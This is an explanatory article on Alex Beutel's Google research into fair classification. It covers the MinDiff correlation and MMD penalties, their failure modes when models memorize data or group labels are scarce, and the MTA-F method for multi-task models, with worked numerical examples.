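# Alex Beutel's Google work on fairness and accuracy: MinDiff with kernel penalties and fairness in multi-task learning

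## The problem the two papers set out to solve

Research on group fairness in machine learning compares how a model treats different groups of people, often by checking whether it wrongly flags or rejects people in one group more often than people in another. Alex Beutel, a computer scientist, worked on this question at Google Research, where he co-founded a team on responsible machine learning. Two papers he co-wrote there both address how to train a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) so that its mistakes fall more evenly across groups while it stays nearly as accurate as before.

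*Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (Prost, Qian and colleagues, 2019) deals with a classifier that has a single task. Flavien Prost is the first of its six authors and Beutel the last, and it appeared at the "ML with Guarantees" workshop of NeurIPS 2019, a large machine-learning conference. *Understanding and Improving Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) deals with models that perform several tasks at once. Yuyan Wang is the first of its six authors and Beutel the third, and it appeared in August 2021 at KDD, the main conference on data mining. Prost, Jilin Chen and Ed Chi wrote both papers with Beutel, so the work is more a group's than his alone. According to his online CV, Beutel left Google in June 2023 for OpenAI, where he leads research on the safety of its models.

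### False positives and equal opportunity

Suppose a website uses a classifier to remove toxic comments. This example comes from *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (Prost and Beutel, 2020), the blog post that announced Google's software for the method. The classifier gives each comment a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the comment is toxic, and the site removes every comment that scores above some threshold. A false positive is a harmless comment that the site removes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all harmless comments that it removes.

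Now split the harmless comments by who wrote them. Say that 1,000 come from speakers of a regional dialect and 1,000 from everyone else, and that the classifier removes 100 of the dialect speakers' comments and 40 of the others'. The rates are 0.10 and 0.04. The FPR gap, which is the absolute difference between them, is 0.06, and their ratio is 2.5. In symbols,

FPR gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0)|

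where Y is the true label (0 for harmless), Ŷ is the classifier's decision (1 for "remove") and A marks the group.

The gap can shrink while the ratio stays the same. If the site became far more lenient and removed only 10 and 4 comments, the ratio would still be 2.5, but the gap would shrink to 0.006. Google's researchers often publish only ratios for live products and keep the underlying error rates confidential, so readers can't calculate the gap in those cases.

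When the gap is zero, the classifier satisfies equal opportunity as both papers use the term. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, but defined it with true positive rates. The positive label is the good one in their running example, where people who will repay a loan should have the same chance of getting it, whatever group they belong to. In comment moderation, the positive label is the bad one, so treating people who write harmless comments fairly requires equal false positive rates. The two versions differ only in which outcome gets the label 1. Hardt and his co-authors also defined a stricter criterion, equalized odds, which requires both rates to match across groups.

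A simpler test, demographic parity, requires the site to remove the same share of comments from each group. Even a perfect classifier fails this test if one group posts more toxic comments. It always passes equal opportunity, which compares errors, because it makes none. But as Hardt and colleagues point out, a predictor that gives every case the same answer also passes trivially. A site that removes nothing, for example, has an FPR gap of zero. A small gap is therefore meaningful only alongside some measure of how well the classifier works.

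### Why fairness and accuracy pull apart

Suppose the dialect has a slang word that appears in both insults and friendly banter. The classifier gives the word some weight because it helps catch insults, and that weight causes the 60 extra removals. Training that narrows the gap has to reduce the word's influence, so some real insults stay up. More generally, ordinary training already looks for the settings with the lowest loss, which measures how badly the model's predictions fit the training labels. Adding a second requirement can raise the lowest achievable loss or leave it unchanged, but it can't lower it.

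The classifier could also close the gap by removing 60 more harmless comments from everyone else. Both rates would then be 0.10 and the gap would be zero, but no dialect speaker would be better off. The formula does not distinguish this from a real improvement.

In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved that when the true rate of positives differs between groups, any method that learns "fair representations" (internal encodings of the input that hide group membership) must accept a minimum amount of error across the groups combined. This helps explain why some fairness methods lose accuracy. But hiding group membership altogether is a stronger demand than equalizing false positive rates, so the theorem doesn't show that closing a gap in those rates must reduce accuracy.

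A better model sometimes narrows the gap between groups without any added fairness measure. In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied a live Google classifier that enforced a product policy. Replacing a simple linear model with a small neural network lowered the false positive rate (FPR) ratio from 2.62 to 1.44 for one group and from 1.76 to 1.25 for a second. However, the false positive rate itself rose for the second group and for everyone else.

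With two measures in play, it is often impossible to call one model simply better than another. Researchers borrow an idea from economics here. One model Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other available model dominates. Take four invented classifiers:

| Model | Accuracy | FPR gap |
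|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.02 |
| 3 | 87% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 84% | 0.01 |

Model 2 dominates model 3 because it is more accurate and has a smaller gap, so nobody who cares only about these two measures has a reason to pick model 3. Models 1, 2 and 4 form the frontier. Choosing among them means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, which the measurements alone don't determine. The frontier also depends on which models are available. If someone found a fifth model with 90% accuracy and a gap of 0.02, models 1 and 2 would no longer be on the frontier.

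Both papers try to improve the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Their methods add a fairness penalty to the training loss, which grows as the model's scores differ more between groups. The penalty is multiplied by a fairness weight, λ, so it has no effect when λ is 0. Raising λ usually shrinks the gap between groups but loses some accuracy, so each method can produce a series of models with different trade-offs. One method is better than another if its models are more accurate for the same gap, or have a smaller gap for the same accuracy.

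### When one model has several jobs

Many production systems predict more than one thing. A website, for example, might predict both whether a comment is toxic and whether it is spam. It could use two models or a single multi-task model with two outputs. In the standard multi-task design, which Wang and colleagues study, shared layers first turn the comment into a list of numbers. Two small separate networks, called heads, then use that list, one to score toxicity and the other to score spam. Training adjusts each head based on errors in its own task, and adjusts the shared layers based on errors in both.

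In multi-task learning, a task with few labelled examples can benefit from what the shared layers learn on a related task, and one model takes less compute to run than two. But the tasks have to share the limited capacity of those layers, and joint training can improve one task at the expense of the other.

Fairness doubles the number of things to watch. Each task has its own error rate and its own FPR gap, so two tasks give four measures. The obvious way to extend a fairness penalty to this case is to minimize

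α[L₁ + λ₁F₁] + (1 − α)[L₂ + λ₂F₂]

where L₁ and L₂ are the ordinary losses for the two tasks, F₁ and F₂ are their fairness penalties, and α sets how much the first task counts against the second. There are now three weights to choose. Dominance also becomes harder to establish, because a model that wins on three measures and loses slightly on the fourth does not dominate anything. The method of Wang and her co-authors, MTA-F, departs from this formula by sending different fairness penalties to the shared layers and to the heads.

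### What a usable method had to do

Hardt and his co-authors had already proposed a remedy that needs no retraining, which is to keep the classifier as it is and give each group its own threshold. The website might remove dialect speakers' comments only when they score above 0.8 and everyone else's when they score above 0.7, adjusting the two thresholds until the false positive rates match. The method is simple and, under their assumptions, provably optimal. Google's researchers instead changed how models train, although this takes more work.

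In November 2020, Prost and Beutel set out three requirements for a fairness method, which had emerged from work on Google's products. First, the method must work with few examples for which the demographic group is on record, because users may decline to state their demographics or delete them later. Second, it must be easy to use, meaning it fits into existing models and does not depend on delicate tuning. Third, it must give up as little accuracy as possible, because a less accurate moderation model may let more toxic comments through.

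Scarce group labels rule out a separate threshold for each group, because the site would have to know which group each new comment's author belongs to, and usually it doesn't. A penalty during training needs group labels only for a sample of the training data, and the trained classifier then scores every comment without them.

Adversarial training, Beutel's own earlier approach, also needs group labels only during training, but it is hard to use. Prost and Beutel found that it caused models to degenerate too often. Product teams struggled to iterate on the models, and teams new to the technique became wary of it.

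### From an adversary to a penalty

The adversarial approach goes back to a workshop paper by Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, which built a network with two heads. One predicted the label of interest, and the other, the adversary, predicted the person's group from the network's internal layer. Training improved the adversary's predictions in the usual way, but it reversed the sign of the adversary's training signal before passing it to the layers below, so those layers changed in ways that made the group harder to predict. If the adversary ends up doing no better than chance, the main head has little group information to use.

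They tested this on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records, using a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, with sex as the group. Without an adversary, the model was 82.3% accurate and had an FPR gap of about 0.11. One finding that shaped later work was that knowing the sex of just 500 people, about 1.5% of the training set, was enough to have a marked effect on the fairness measures. A sample of half men and half women helped much more than an unbalanced one, but it also reduced accuracy more.

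The other finding was that the examples used to train the adversary determine which kind of fairness the model learns. Training the adversary on people of all incomes pushes the model toward demographic parity, while training it only on people with low incomes, whose true label in this task is negative, pushes the model toward equal false positive rates. Beutel's later penalties also use only examples with a single true label, which connects them to equal opportunity.

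In the 2019 study of the policy classifier, Beutel and colleagues replaced the adversary with a penalty on a simple statistic, so there was no second network to train. In each small batch of training examples, they took those whose true label was negative, computed the correlation between the model's score and group membership, and added its absolute value, times λ, to the loss. If harmless items from one group tend to score higher, the correlation moves away from zero and the penalty grows. Adversarial training lowered the neural network's FPR ratio from 1.44 to 1.04. The correlation penalty lowered it almost as much, to 1.05, and was much more stable.

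They acknowledged that they had no proof that reducing the correlation reduces the FPR gap, only good results in practice. When they penalized two groups at once, the ratio for the second group fell to 1.11, but that group's false positive rate did not fall. This is uncomfortably close to narrowing the gap by raising the false positive rate for everyone else. They also found that part of the original gap came from the mix of cases, because one group had more items that human raters judged to be just within the rules, where any classifier is likely to make mistakes. They therefore proposed comparing groups only among items with similar human ratings, a refinement that the two later papers leave out of their FPR gap.

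Recommender systems needed a different version, because they rank items and have no threshold above which an item counts as positive. In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) took pairs of items in which the user clicked one and ignored the other, and measured how often the system had ranked the clicked item higher. They gathered the pairs by showing randomly chosen items, in random order, to a small share of users. Their penalty was again a correlation, but between the clicked item's group and the margin by which the model scored that item above the other.

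The group the researchers wanted to protect made up about 0.2% of the items in a large Google recommender. In mixed pairs, with one item from the group and one from outside it, the system was 35.6% more likely to rank the clicked item correctly if that item came from outside the group. The penalty cut that advantage to 2.6%. Overall user engagement did not change in most live tests, but this is less impressive because the group was so small. The penalty also made the system worse at ranking clicked items from outside the group in mixed pairs, and the system began to place the group's items higher than their click rates alone would justify.

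Correlation is a crude measure because it is zero whenever the two groups' average scores are equal, even if far more of one group's harmless comments score above the removal threshold. Prost and colleagues, who named this family of penalties MinDiff, replaced correlation with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the groups' full score distributions.

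## Training one classifier with a penalty on group differences

The correlation and MMD penalties fit into the same training procedure. In November 2020, Google released code for the procedure as an add-on to TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, with a worked example. In *Applying MinDiff to Improve Model Fairness*, Misherghi and Greenspan (2020) took a small neural network that flags toxic comments and narrowed the gap in its false positive rate between comments that mention different religions. The groups here are defined by what a comment is about, not who wrote it, but the steps are the same for both kinds of group.

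### The procedure

1. Choose the error that matters. Train the classifier as usual and compare its error rates across groups. With a threshold of 0.45, Misherghi and Greenspan's classifier wrongly flagged comments mentioning Jews or Muslims more often than comments mentioning Christians. The largest FPR gap was 0.024.
2. Collect two sets of examples for which the group is known and that error is possible. Only a harmless comment can be a false positive, so both sets contain only harmless comments, one set from the disadvantaged groups and one from the majority.
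3. At each training step, score a small batch from each of the two sets and compute the penalty from those scores.
4. Multiply the penalty by λ, which was 1.5 in this example, and add it to the ordinary loss on a batch of the main training data.
5. Train a new copy of the model on the combined loss.
6. Reset the threshold, because the penalty shifts the scores. Misherghi and Greenspan lowered theirs to 0.40, which gave about the same overall false positive rate as before. The gap was then 0.006.

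The last step is needed because a more lenient classifier usually has a smaller gap anyway, so the comparison is informative only if the two models are about equally strict. Even so, the example is a demonstration rather than strong evidence. Misherghi and Greenspan didn't tune the settings and looked at a single measure, so they report the fall from 0.024 to 0.006 without saying how many toxic comments the new model misses.

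In step 2, users can easily pick examples with the wrong label. The census example in TensorFlow's data preparation guide is meant to narrow a gap in false negative rates, which requires people whose true label is positive. The guide's first code sample selects these people. An alternative sample, which the guide describes as equivalent, selects people whose true label is negative, so anyone who copied it would be trying to narrow the gap in false positive rates instead.

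According to TensorFlow's *MinDiff Requirements*, 5,000 examples in each of the two sets has worked well in the past. Misherghi and Greenspan had 9,688 examples for one of their minority groups and 3,906 for the other. Under the same guidance, developers should tune the ordinary model first and treat any use beyond binary classification as experimental.

### What the correlation penalty equalizes

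With the correlation penalty, training minimizes

L + λ |Corr(f(X), A | Y = 0)|

where L is the ordinary loss, f(X) is the model's score, and the condition Y = 0 restricts the penalty to truly negative examples. Because the group label A takes only two values, the correlation has a simple form. Let p be the share of these examples that belong to group 1, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the two groups' mean scores. The covariance of score and group is

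E[f(X)A] − E[f(X)]E[A] = pμ₁ − p[pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀] = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Dividing by the two standard deviations, which are √(p(1 − p)) for the group label and σ for the scores of both groups pooled together, gives

Corr = √(p(1 − p)) × (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

As long as the scores aren't all identical, this is zero exactly when the two groups have equal means, even if their variances differ.

Algebraically, the correlation penalty matches only the mean of the two groups' scores, so it is weaker than Prost and colleagues describe. They suggest that it could not remove the whole gap on census data because it matches only the mean and variance, and Prost and Beutel repeat this in their blog post. The claim on TensorFlow's reference page, that the penalty is zero only when the two distributions are indistinguishable, is even less accurate.

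A small example shows that both descriptions are wrong. Suppose each group has two harmless comments. The model scores group 0's comments 0.5 and 0.5, and group 1's 0.1 and 0.9. Both groups have a mean score of 0.5, so the correlation between score and group is zero, and so is the penalty. But if the site removes every comment scored above 0.6, it removes none of group 0's comments and half of group 1's, so the gap in false positive rates is 0.5.

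### What MMD adds

To compare whole distributions, MMD relies on a kernel, k, a function that measures how similar two scores are. The Gaussian kernel is

k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)² / l²)

which equals 1 when the scores are the same and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The kernel length, l, sets how quickly it falls. If group 0 has scores u₁ to uₘ and group 1 has scores v₁ to vₙ, then

MMD = (1/m²) Σ k(uᵢ, uⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(vᵢ, vⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(uᵢ, vⱼ)

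where each sum runs over all pairs, including each score paired with itself. The first two terms are the average similarity inside each group, and the third is twice the average similarity across groups. (Statisticians usually call this quantity the squared MMD.) Training then minimizes L + λ MMD, again using only truly negative examples.

The MMD can be computed for the same four comments with a kernel length of 0.1. Group 0's scores are identical, so their average similarity is 1. In group 1, each score has a similarity of 1 with itself and almost 0 with the other, so the average is about 0.5. Every cross-group pair is 0.4 apart, which gives a similarity of exp(−16), or almost 0. The MMD is therefore about 1 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.5, which is close to the maximum of 2 even though the correlation is zero.

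With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, the MMD is zero only if the two groups' score distributions are identical. The false positive rates then match at every threshold, so a product team can move the threshold later without making the rates differ again. But equal opportunity requires the rates to match only at the threshold in use. A penalty on the whole distribution also pushes together scores far below the threshold, where the differences affect nobody, and this can reduce accuracy.

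### Choosing the kernel, its length and λ

The shape of the kernel seems to matter little. Prost and colleagues also tried the Laplace kernel, exp(−|u − v| / l), and got similar results.

Kernel length matters much more. If it is too long, all scores look nearly alike and MMD turns back into a comparison of means. In the four-comment example, raising the length l from 0.1 to 1 cuts the MMD from 1.5 to 0.06, and at a length of 10 it is less than 0.00001. If the length is too short, the penalty reacts to trivial differences. It can also become flat, because scores that already count as completely dissimilar still do after a small change. At a length of 0.1 in the example, the MMD is large, but changing any one score slightly barely affects it, so the gradient is almost zero. Real batches contain many more scores, and usually some are close enough together to avoid this.

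Prost and colleagues tested different Gaussian kernel lengths at three values of λ (0.1, 1 and 5). Accuracy fell slightly as they shortened the kernel from 10 to 0.1 and sharply below that, while the FPR gap was smallest at intermediate lengths. The best trade-off was between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the model's scores. They guessed that setting the length near this standard deviation would also work elsewhere. TensorFlow adopted this rule as its suggested first guess and made 0.1 the default. Those values assume scores between 0 and 1. Some classifiers output raw scores on a wider scale, and TensorFlow suggests on its *model_remediation.min_diff.losses.MMDLoss* page that these be converted to probabilities before computing the penalty.

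No comparable rule exists for λ. Misherghi and Greenspan advise experimenting, since the right value depends on the model and on how much accuracy the product can lose. A λ that works for one penalty won't necessarily work for the other, because the absolute correlation can't exceed 1, while MMD can reach 2.

### Results in two Google products

Prost and colleagues tested MMD on two live systems. One was a classifier whose positive label is an undesirable outcome for the user. They set each model's threshold to catch the same share of the truly positive items. The protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD. They describe performance on the main task as neutral in both cases.

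That is a big improvement over correlation, but harmless items from the protected group were still almost three times as likely to be wrongly marked. Because the paper gives no ratio for the classifier without a penalty, readers can't tell how much either method narrowed the gap.

The other system was a large recommender. Prost and colleagues measured the gap in ranking accuracy between clicked items inside and outside the group, a metric from Beutel's earlier study of recommenders. They computed the gap separately for different levels of user satisfaction after the click and added the results. The correlation penalty reduced the total by 60%, and MMD cut what remained by 65%, leaving about 14% of the original gap. Online experiments found a neutral effect on the system overall.

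The researchers did not name either product or either group, and they gave no underlying error rates, sample sizes or margins of error. They also did not put a number on "neutral". The results are good evidence that MMD was practical at Google's scale, but weaker evidence about how much it helps, because nobody outside the company can check them. By November 2020, according to Prost and Beutel, Google had launched improvements from this work in several classifiers that moderate content.

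### The state of the software

Nobody appears to maintain the public library any more. The Python package site piwheels lists the last release of *tensorflow-model-remediation* as version 0.1.7.1, from 11 May 2022. Its GitHub repository (TensorFlow, 2020) last changed on 6 March 2023 and is now archived. TensorFlow's online tutorial ran successfully in July 2024 and repeats the result of 0.006, but by default it downloads a model Google had already trained, so the run doesn't show that training still works.

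MinDiff is short enough to write from scratch, as *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) does in its study of fair classification with closed language models. Its version uses a Gaussian kernel of length 0.1 and extends the penalty to more than two groups by comparing each group's distribution of predictions with the distribution for everyone, then averaging the results. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) tests a new method against four established ones, including an MMD penalty that it doesn't call MinDiff. Neither paper documents use in a live product.

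### Models that memorize their training data

The most serious known failure occurs in large models. In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) tested MinDiff on neural networks of different sizes, including some large enough to fit every training label. One of their two image datasets was CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The task was to recognize blond hair, and the groups were men and women. Only 6% of the blond people were men, and models trained without MinDiff missed a far larger share of them than of the blond women. The researchers therefore applied the penalty to the positive examples, here the blond people, and measured the gap in false negative rates.

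In the smallest network, MinDiff with λ at 1.5 reduced the gap from 0.49 to 0.37, while the error rate on test images rose from 4.7% to 5.5%. In the largest network, the gap went from 0.43 to 0.42, a change within the margin of error, and the error rate still rose from 5.0% to 5.4%. Results had the same pattern on the other dataset, Waterbirds. Its images show birds against land or water, and the background served as the group.

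Once a network has memorized its training data, it gives every blond person in that data a score near 1. The scores for blond men and blond women are then almost identical, so the MMD is close to zero and the penalty has no further effect. The network still misses many blond men in new photographs, but the penalty depends only on the training data. Any penalty based on differences in error has this weakness, but a penalty for demographic parity doesn't, because a model that fits every label perfectly can still give positive predictions to different shares of each group.

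Anything that stops the network from fitting its training data perfectly might therefore restore the effect. Veldanda and colleagues tried three established techniques. Early stopping ends training when the loss on held-out data stops improving. Weight decay penalizes large network weights. Flooding replaces the ordinary loss L with |L − b| + b, so that training pushes L back up whenever it falls below the floor b.

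To compare the results, they gave men and women separate thresholds after training, chosen to keep the gap at or below 0.10, and then measured the error rate. Some of their results for CelebA, with λ at 1.5 wherever they used MinDiff, were:

| Training method | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.92% | 6.51% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff alone | 6.36% | 6.54% | 6.07% |
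| MinDiff, weight decay of 0.001 | 5.82% | 6.53% | 5.08% |
| MinDiff, weight decay of 0.1 | 6.15% | 5.82% | 6.57% |
| MinDiff, early stopping | 6.37% | 5.63% | 4.70% |
| MinDiff, flooding at 0.1 | 6.30% | 5.25% | 4.67% |

MinDiff alone did not beat an ordinary model with separate thresholds at any of these sizes. Adding early stopping or flooding made the large network the best of all. The penalty probably contributed, since raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 with early stopping lowered the large network's error from 5.45% to 4.70%. Without early stopping, raising λ did not help.

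No technique was best everywhere. Flooding did little on Waterbirds, where early stopping and weight decay worked well, and the stronger weight decay made the large CelebA network worse. Stopping based on the ordinary loss gave the 4.70% in the table, while using the combined loss gave 6.80%. The comparison is limited because it depends on separate thresholds for each group, which usually aren't possible in the products MinDiff was built for.

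Veldanda and colleagues also warn in their abstract that MinDiff is very sensitive to batch size in smaller models. But in their detailed results, smaller batches helped only in networks just about large enough to memorize the training data, and made no noticeable difference in networks well above or below that size.

### Too few group labels

A model can also memorize the examples used for the penalty, even if it hasn't memorized the rest. This matters because Prost and Beutel presented MinDiff as a method for products with demographic data on only a few users. In *FRAPPÉ* (2024), Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues at Google, including Prost, trained classifiers on the Adult census data but kept the group labels for only 0.1% of the training examples, a few dozen people. The FPR gap among those people quickly vanished, while the gap on test data kept growing.

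Early stopping prevented this, but it also cut short learning of the main task. The resulting models were hardly better than the crude alternative of using an ordinary classifier and giving a random share of people the more favorable outcome regardless of its decision.

A few dozen labelled people is an extreme case. Beutel's 2017 adversarial experiment had a marked effect with 500, and Ţifrea and colleagues mention another study in which fairness penalties remained effective with group labels for 10% of the data. The claim about scarce labels is therefore reasonable for hundreds or thousands of examples but wrong for dozens.

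Their remedy is to leave the classifier alone and train a small correction to its output:

corrected score = original score + T(x)

x is the information about the person or item, and T is a simple model, often a weighted sum of the inputs. The scores are raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities. Training T minimizes the sum of the distance between the corrected and original predictions and λ times a fairness penalty such as MMD. The distance needs no labels of any kind, so it can use all the data. Unlike a separate threshold for each group, the correction doesn't require knowing the person's group when the classifier makes a decision.

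For logistic regression and similar linear models, Ţifrea and colleagues proved that minimizing the penalty plus a distance from the original model is equivalent to retraining with the penalty. The average loss of such a model has the form F(θ) − θ·g, where θ is the model's settings, F is a convex function and g is a fixed summary of the data. The original model, θ₀, has the lowest loss, so the slope of F at θ₀ equals g. The distance of any other model from the original is defined as F(θ) − F(θ₀) − g·(θ − θ₀), which equals the loss plus a constant. Adding the same penalty to the loss or to the distance therefore gives the same model for every penalty weight λ, and the two methods have identical Pareto frontiers.

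The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the experiments suggest that a linear correction works nearly as well as MinDiff for them. On four datasets, a three-layer network with the correction had a frontier similar to that of a network trained with MinDiff from the start. On the Adult data, the 80 training runs used to trace the frontier took 85.4 minutes with MinDiff and 11.7 minutes with the correction, including the time to train the original model.

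When only 0.1% of the data had group labels, both methods reached similarly small FPR gaps, but only the correction kept the error rate low. It did so even without early stopping, which MinDiff users would have to tune. Ţifrea and colleagues ran this test only on the Adult data and call it a proof of concept. Still, the result is a good reason for a team with very few group labels to finish training its classifier before fitting the fairness correction.

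## Training a model that does several tasks

Training one model for two tasks can change how evenly its mistakes are spread across groups. Wang and colleagues measured this before adding any fairness penalty. For each pair of tasks, they trained a joint model that weighted both tasks equally and a separate model for each task. Each single-task model had the same layers as the joint model, except the other task's head. They compared mistakes for men and women and averaged the results over 100 runs.

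On CelebA, the models predicted whether annotators had labelled a celebrity "attractive" and whether the person was smiling. On Adult, they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether the person had any capital gains.

| Task | Error, separate | Error, joint | FPR gap, separate | FPR gap, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, attractive | 20.30% | 20.35% | 0.2716 | 0.2846 |
| CelebA, smiling | 7.84% | 7.83% | 0.0145 | 0.0137 |
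| Adult, income | 16.59% | 16.56% | 0.1200 | 0.1205 |
| Adult, capital gains | 13.13% | 12.99% | 0.0661 | 0.0738 |

The capital-gains task is the most worrying case because it became slightly more accurate while its gap grew by 11.6%, so a team that watched only accuracy would have seen an improvement. The changes are small in absolute terms, though. The gap for capital gains grew by about 8 people in 1,000, and the gap for smiling shrank by less than 1 in 1,000. The gap for "attractive" was already 0.27 before joint training made it a little worse.

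The experiment doesn't show what caused the changes. One plausible cause is that the shared layers learn features that help predict income, some of which differ between men and women, and the capital-gains head uses those features too.

Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *Fairness in Multi-Task Learning via Wasserstein Barycenters*, also compared joint and separate models, but for demographic parity. They measured the largest gap between two groups in the share of people who score below any given level. On Californian census data, the gap between men and women in predictions of whether a person had moved home was 0.042 with a separate model and 0.080 with a joint one. However, they had tuned the joint model for its other task, predicting income, and it was also worse at predicting moves. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, joint training made almost no difference to the racial gap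 in predicted reoffending (0.289 against 0.291).

Wang and colleagues also trained 10,000 joint models on Adult with different task weights. The models on the Pareto frontier for the two error rates were far from the frontier for the two FPR gaps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fairness frontier ignores accuracy. It can include models that were trained with almost no weight on one task and make the same prediction for nearly everyone on it, which brings that task's FPR gap close to zero.

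### One penalty per task

The obvious remedy is to give each task its own fairness penalty. The earlier formula for two tasks extends to any number:

Σ wₜ [Lₜ + λₜFₜ]

Here wₜ is the weight of task t, and Fₜ is the MMD or correlation penalty on that task's truly negative examples.

Wang and colleagues also list the FPR gap itself as an option. Training can't use this gap directly because its gradient is almost always zero, since a tiny change in a score rarely changes a decision. A practical version must use scores instead of decisions, for example by comparing the two groups' mean scores.

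Each task's penalty changes the shared layers as well as the task's own head. Wang and colleagues consider this a poor use of the model's limited capacity for some examples. On the website that scores comments for both toxicity and spam, a polite advertisement is spam but isn't toxic, so it can be a false positive for toxicity but never for spam. Its share of the toxicity penalty still changes the shared layers, which the spam task also uses.

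### How MTA-F divides the penalty

MTA-F keeps the ordinary losses as they are and splits each task's fairness penalty in two. At each training step, it does the following for every task t:

1. Compute the full penalty, Fₜ, on all examples in the batch that are negative on task t.
2. Find the task's exclusive negatives, which are negative on task t and positive on every other task. For toxicity, these are the harmless spam comments. For spam, they are the toxic comments that aren't spam.
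3. Compute the same kind of penalty on the exclusive negatives alone. Call this Hₜ, the head penalty.
4. Subtract it from the full penalty to get the remainder, Sₜ = Fₜ − Hₜ.
5. Update the task's head using the gradient of wₜ[Lₜ + λₜrₜHₜ].

Once it has done this for every task, it updates the shared layers using the gradient of Σ wₜ[Lₜ + λₜSₜ].

The new setting, rₜ, is the head-to-shared ratio. Doubling it doubles the weight of the head penalty without changing the shared layers' penalty. With two tasks, developers have to choose two ratios in addition to the original three weights.

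Like the single-task penalties, MTA-F needs group labels for only some examples. Developers aiming for equalized odds add matching penalties on the positive examples.

According to Wang and colleagues, MTA-F lets each head deal with unfairness specific to its own task while the shared layers deal with unfairness common to several tasks, which should leave more capacity for accuracy. In their experiments, MTA-F achieved lower average errors and gaps than using one penalty per task. But they didn't measure how the layers used their capacity, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

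The split has two side effects. First, the heads and the shared layers are now trained on different objectives, so there is no single loss to track to see whether training is working. Second, no head is penalized for examples that are negative on every task. On most websites, that would be most comments, since most are neither toxic nor spam.

### A reward for widening a gap

The subtraction in step 4 causes a more serious problem. For example, suppose there are two tasks and the penalty is the absolute difference between the two groups' mean scores. Suppose also that in each group, half of task 1's negatives are exclusive and half are shared (negative on both tasks).

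| Task 1's negatives | Group 0 mean | Group 1 mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Exclusive | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| All | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The full penalty is 0.2 and the head penalty is 0.6, so the remainder is −0.4. Training tries to push that remainder even lower.

If the shared layers then change so that group 1's exclusive negatives score 1.0 instead of 0.8, the model becomes less fair. The difference among exclusive negatives rises to 0.8, and the difference among all negatives rises to 0.3. But the remainder falls from −0.4 to −0.5, which counts as an improvement in training the shared layers.

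This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Let e be group 1's mean minus group 0's among the exclusive negatives, and let s be the same difference among the shared negatives. As long as e and the overall difference are both positive, the remainder is

(s + e)/2 − e = (s − e)/2

so raising e always lowers it, whether or not the remainder is already negative. Lowering s does too. In the example s is −0.2, so that would widen the difference among shared negatives as well, in the opposite direction.

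MMD can have the same effect. If the shared negatives have identical score distributions in both groups and half of each group's negatives are exclusive, the full MMD is a quarter of the head MMD. The remainder is then −3/4 times the head MMD, and training the shared layers can lower it by pushing the groups' exclusive negatives further apart.

Wang and colleagues note that the remainder differs from a penalty computed on the shared negatives, but they don't discuss this incentive. The head penalty counteracts it by pulling the exclusive negatives back together, and so does the ordinary loss, which rises when truly negative examples get high scores. These effects may be strong enough in practice, which would explain why MTA-F could still do well in their experiments. Raising λₜ strengthens the head penalty and the unwanted incentive equally, while raising rₜ strengthens only the head penalty.

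A simple alternative would be to compute the shared layers' penalty directly on the shared negatives. That penalty would be 0.2 in the example and could never fall below zero.

### What to monitor

Anyone using MTA-F should track each group's false positive rate on held-out data, separately for each task's exclusive negatives, its shared negatives and all its negatives together. Equal opportunity depends only on the rate for all negatives, but differences between groups on the exclusive and shared negatives can cancel out in that rate if they run in opposite directions. In the example, the groups differ by 0.2 overall but by 0.6 within a subset.

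Logging the head penalty and the remainder separately during training also helps. A negative remainder means the groups differ more on the exclusive negatives than on all negatives. If the gap on exclusive negatives keeps growing, the first thing to try is a higher rₜ. If that fails, one penalty per task is safer because it involves no subtraction.

The number of exclusive negatives matters too. If they make up 4% of the data, a batch of 512 examples contains about 20, with perhaps only a few from the smaller group. The penalty is then very noisy, and if one group has none, there is nothing to compare. More tasks make this worse. With ten unrelated tasks, each positive half the time, only one example in 1,024 would be an exclusive negative for any given task.

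### MTA-F in an outside test

Roy and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Learning to Teach Fairness-aware Deep Multi-task Learning*, raise the same concern about large numbers of tasks. They also object that MTA-F users have to tune too many weights. Even without the ratios, T tasks need 2T weights, and the weights stay fixed throughout training although the best balance may change.

Their own method, L2T-FMT, trains each task on either the ordinary loss or the fairness loss at any one time, rather than on their sum. A second network, the teacher, chooses between the two for each task as training proceeds. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning and gets a positive reward for a choice only if accuracy and fairness both beat their best values so far. Because the losses aren't added, the method needs no fairness weights. It still has T task weights, which an existing technique, GradNorm, adjusts automatically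 so that no task dominates. L2T-FMT does require training a second network, as adversarial methods do.

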